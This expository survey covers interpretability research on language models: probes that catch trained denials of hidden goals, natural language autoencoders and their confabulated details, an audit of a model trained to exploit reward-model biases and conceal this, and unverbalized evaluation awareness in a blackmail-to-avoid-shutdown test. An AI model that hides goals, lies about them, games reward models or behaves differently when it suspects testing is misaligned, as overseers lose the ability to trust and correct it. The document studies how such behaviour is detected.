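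An inactive detector can also be correct when it seems to have failed. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), researchers trained models to pursue hidden goals and deny having them, then used probes to detect the false denials. At a false alarm rate of 2%, the probes detected 94% of one model's denials to users on an "enterprise" plan, but only 2%, no more than chance, to users on a free plan. The researchers argue that the model may not have believed it had the goal when talking to free users, in which case its denial wasn't a lie. After they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.93. They needed this and several other investigations to interpret the missing alarms, even though they had trained the model and knew what it was hiding.

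## Sentences generated from activations, and whether a model knows it is being tested

A feature's label summarises many passages, and a researcher has to find the relevant feature before its label is useful. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, turn one activation from one passage into a few short paragraphs of English. Anthropic uses them to look for what a model leaves out of its answers, such as a suspicion that the conversation is a test. A language model writes these paragraphs, and a careful reader could infer much of their content from the passage alone, even though they read like a report of what the model is thinking.

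### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbalizer V, receives an activation h where it would normally receive the vector for a token, and it writes an explanation z. The second copy, the reconstructor R, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It receives z, but not h or the original passage, and outputs an estimate of h. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared error:

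loss = E‖h − R(z)‖², with z drawn from V(h)

The usual measure of success is explained variance, as with SAEs. For example, if always predicting the average activation gives a squared error of 0.5 and R's estimates give 0.15, R explains 70% of the variance.

R learns by ordinary regression. V outputs words, which can't change by tiny amounts, so it learns by reinforcement. Training samples explanations and makes those with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. When the researchers skipped preparation, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

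They therefore added a first stage. They cut passages off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to the cut. They then trained V to produce the summary from the activation at the last token, and R to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Training on the reconstruction error then raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

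Claude Opus 4.5 worked only from the text, without access to any activations. Its instructions were to list the four or five features of the text that a model would most need to predict what comes next. One passage, about arrests at the Korean court in 1519, stops at "the Annals of the Jos". The summary covers the unfinished name of the Joseon dynasty, the formal style of a chronicle and the cabinet meeting that the passage is about to describe. V therefore starts out imitating text-based guesses about what a model would represent.

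The second stage keeps the incentive to restate the context. The model computes an activation from the preceding text, and R starts with the same layers that computed it, so an exact copy of the text could be an excellent explanation by this measure. The explanations sometimes quote the passage, but they can't reproduce all of it because they have fewer than 500 tokens and the training passages are longer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that describing the model's own processing may be a better use of the limited space.

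### Details that are false but fit the theme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations from Claude's NLAs often included details that weren't in the passage. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about a passage's theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the subject. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

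Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The preceding text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' explanations. For example, one text gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gives "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". However, a different model that had only the explanations picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The check counts a claim as unsupported even if it correctly describes what the model expected to come next, so the error rate for claims about the model itself could be lower. It could also be higher, since nobody can look up whether those claims are true.

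The loss does little to discourage a false detail. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that changing a single claim in a true explanation increased the reconstruction's error by 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for substituting the explanation of a different activation. The reconstruction moved, but almost at right angles to its existing error, so the error barely grew. For example, if a reconstruction misses its target by 0.5 and a false claim moves it by 0.05 at right angles to that error, the new error is √(0.5² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.502, an increase of only 0.5%.

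Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed 1,517 specific claims in explanations from an NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. Reconstruction was good overall but depended noticeably on only about 2% of the claims. That figure is a lower bound, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, reconstruction seems to depend mainly on the explanation's gist. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, conclude more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

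Some true information earns no reward either. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that narrows it to "left or right" is informative, but it doesn't help R, because the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four directions. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, R recovers the activation from both the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, so ruling out "up" and "down" helps. Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in false claims.

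### Editing the plan for a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhymes for a couplet's second line before it starts writing that line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a couplet from that paper, whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation at the line break already contained several references to a rabbit.

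They rewrote that explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through R and used the difference to steer the model at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = R(edited) − R(original)

With α at 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers count the steering as successful only about half the time, because it also produced lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku with an NLA trained at a different layer.

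This is evidence that the activation at the line break affects the rhyme. It supports the "rabbit" part of the explanation but not the rest, which included a "Foolish poetry!" header that was not in the prompt. Because the edit put "mouse" into the text, the steering could have made that word more likely everywhere.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steering with the difference made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. The edit didn't mention a specific number, so it must have affected something earlier than the choice of answer. However, the tendency to give even numbers was fragile and did not appear through Anthropic's public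 interface.

### Russian replies and a hidden motive

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the explanations referred to the eventual language long before the model used it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. In one conversation, references to Russian began before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

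Finding the data confirmed the cause, but the NLA may not have been needed to suggest it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. Claude Opus 4.1 listed the faulty translations first in nine of ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 included them in its first three guesses in six of ten. The planned rhyme and two other findings from the NLA paper were also among the first three guesses most of the time.

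The results on Anthropic's auditing benchmark are harder to explain away. The benchmark's target is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study listing 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An auditing agent succeeds if it discovers that the model knows it is exploiting such biases. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, and agents with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

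The NLA's training text didn't include the Oxford documents, but V began as a copy of the model under audit, which had learned from them. A successful explanation might therefore draw on what V retained from those documents as well as on the activation. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to expose the motive, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the sentence describes what the activation contained.

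### Did Claude Opus 4.6 suspect a test?

In Anthropic's blackmail test, a model could use an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Opus 4.6 declined, and in one run its written reasoning never mentioned that this might be a test. An explanation from that run contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured evaluation awareness, or whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, by having a language model check the explanations for 50 random tokens from each response. One reference to a test was enough to flag the response. On a test of destructive coding, they flagged 16% of responses, none of which mentioned a test openly. They flagged 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

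These percentages measure how often responses are flagged, not degrees of belief. If one explanation in 1,000 contained a stray reference to a test, and errors were independent, 4.9% of responses with 50 explanations each would still be flagged (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model openly mentioned being tested, and explanations taken right beside such a remark could show no sign of it.

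There is no record of what the model believed, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the measure followed:

- They compared tests with real use. More than 5% of responses were flagged on 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same each time, though several changes were within the noise.
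- They steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, using the difference between activations on a prompt that announces a test and on a matched control. The measure rose or fell accordingly on all six tests.

The first two checks change the text. Test prompts often have a recognizable format, and an explanation such as "Consistent with swebench task format" could restate that format even if the model doesn't suspect a test. Steering is the best of the three checks because it leaves the prompt unchanged. But the researchers added the steering vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the result shows only that an NLA can put an injected signal into words. A flagged response in an ordinary run may not reflect the same signal.

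Other evidence suggests that models recognise more tests than they mention. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time, while unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. The question itself may have prompted the recognition.

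Donnelly and colleagues tried to supply the missing record by training Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign "§" to its answer whenever it takes a prompt for a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU, but in less than 1% when the prompt stated that this was not an evaluation. The researchers then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. Over four datasets, the best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.66, a method that converts activations into likely words reached 0.72, and a model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.63. On one of the datasets, all three were close to chance. The researchers did not test NLAs. The sign also depends mostly on whether a prompt looks like an exam question, so it is an imperfect label for suspicion in a scenario like the blackmail test.

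Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already reported using interpretability tools to study unspoken evaluation awareness, again with no way to check the readings. Steering against this awareness is most useful for the separate question of whether it changes behaviour, because behaviour, unlike belief, can be observed. If suppressing the representation makes Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more than steering with a random vector of equal strength does, then some of its good behaviour in tests depended on that representation, whatever it is called. Such steering has shifted safety-related behaviour in other models, but Donnelly and colleagues note that the size and even the direction of the shift varied.

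### What someone with only the text could answer

Before NLAs existed, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* whether descriptions of activations convey anything beyond the input. They use "privileged information" to mean what one can learn only from inside the model. They tested two methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), on models with eight billion parameters. Patchscopes inserts an activation into another run of a model and has that model continue a prompt. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations.

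Earlier work had evaluated these methods with questions such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues gave the same questions and the original text to a model with no access to activations. With Llama 3.1, this model answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 64% for LIT and 38% for Patchscopes. With Ministral, it beat both methods. They also trained a model to rebuild the input from the activations, and answers based on the rebuilt text were about as accurate as LIT's on most tasks. A model can therefore score well on these questions using only the input and general knowledge.

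To separate what the two models knew, researchers fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people. LIT named a person's country correctly 72% of the time when it matched what the name suggested, but 3% of the time when they shuffled the countries among the names. When names and attributes were all made up, both methods scored zero on every question, although the target had learned the answers. In the reverse case, where only the describing model had been trained on the made-up world, LIT gave answers from that world between 12% and 45% of the time. A faithful description would have contained none of these answers, though lucky guesses from a short list could account for part of the score.

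*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a reply. Like LIT, an activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, but its training set is more varied and has about a million examples. One test used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. Given activations from prompts that did not contain the word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. Reconstructing the prompt could not have revealed the word, so some descriptions do convey privileged information, at least about secrets introduced by fine-tuning.

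NLAs also have a result in their favour. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B for a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with NLA explanations of a few activations than with the document. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the document, did much better than Qwen did with either. The information was therefore in the text, and Qwen's activations carried it in a form that Qwen could not report when asked. How much an NLA adds thus depends on the reader, and a safety team would normally have a strong model to read the transcript. Training an NLA for longer does not always help either, since scores on the period of a book peaked early and then fell while reconstruction kept improving.

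### Predicting what an edit will change

An explanation should be judged by whether it helps predict what the model will do, beyond what a capable reader can predict from the text. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues made this comparison on behaviour they found in ordinary use. For example, Gemma 3 27B misreported the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. After they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the error.

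They collected 1,294 claims that a given edit to a prompt would change Gemma's behaviour, about half of them true. A predicting model judged each claim from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to one of three tools. The table gives the AUROC for three predicting models.

| Evidence | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
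| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE features and their descriptions | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the three, and the NLA made Gemini much worse. More calls, more tokens and better instructions made no difference with Opus 4.8, and the result was the same when the model under study was Qwen3-8B.

The explanations usually covered both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected them. Of the 479 claims where the edit did matter, only three had NLA text that included a statement that one caused the other. Vaguer clues to a connection appeared in the text for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, but adding them to a prediction from the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

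The explanations helped the predictor in some cases and misled it in others. Gemma once recommended a model that can't generate text for a chatbot. The explanations didn't mention this limitation, which correctly suggested that a reminder about chatbots would not help. In another case, Gemma chose the Twitch channel "xqc" because it was the default value in an unrelated tool. The explanations were full of references to famous streamers, which led the predictor to reject the right cause.

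The test favours predicting from the text, because editing the prompt can remove every cause it covers and the tools could only read activations. Letting them intervene would have come close to running the experiment. Oracles and NLAs have done well on fine-tuned secrets, which tend to stand out because they appear nowhere in the prompt. A suspicion of being tested falls somewhere between these cases, since the text contains the cues but doesn't show whether the model has acted on them. A fair trial would give one predictor the transcript and another the transcript plus the NLA's explanations, then ask both how the model's behaviour will change when researchers suppress its evaluation awareness.
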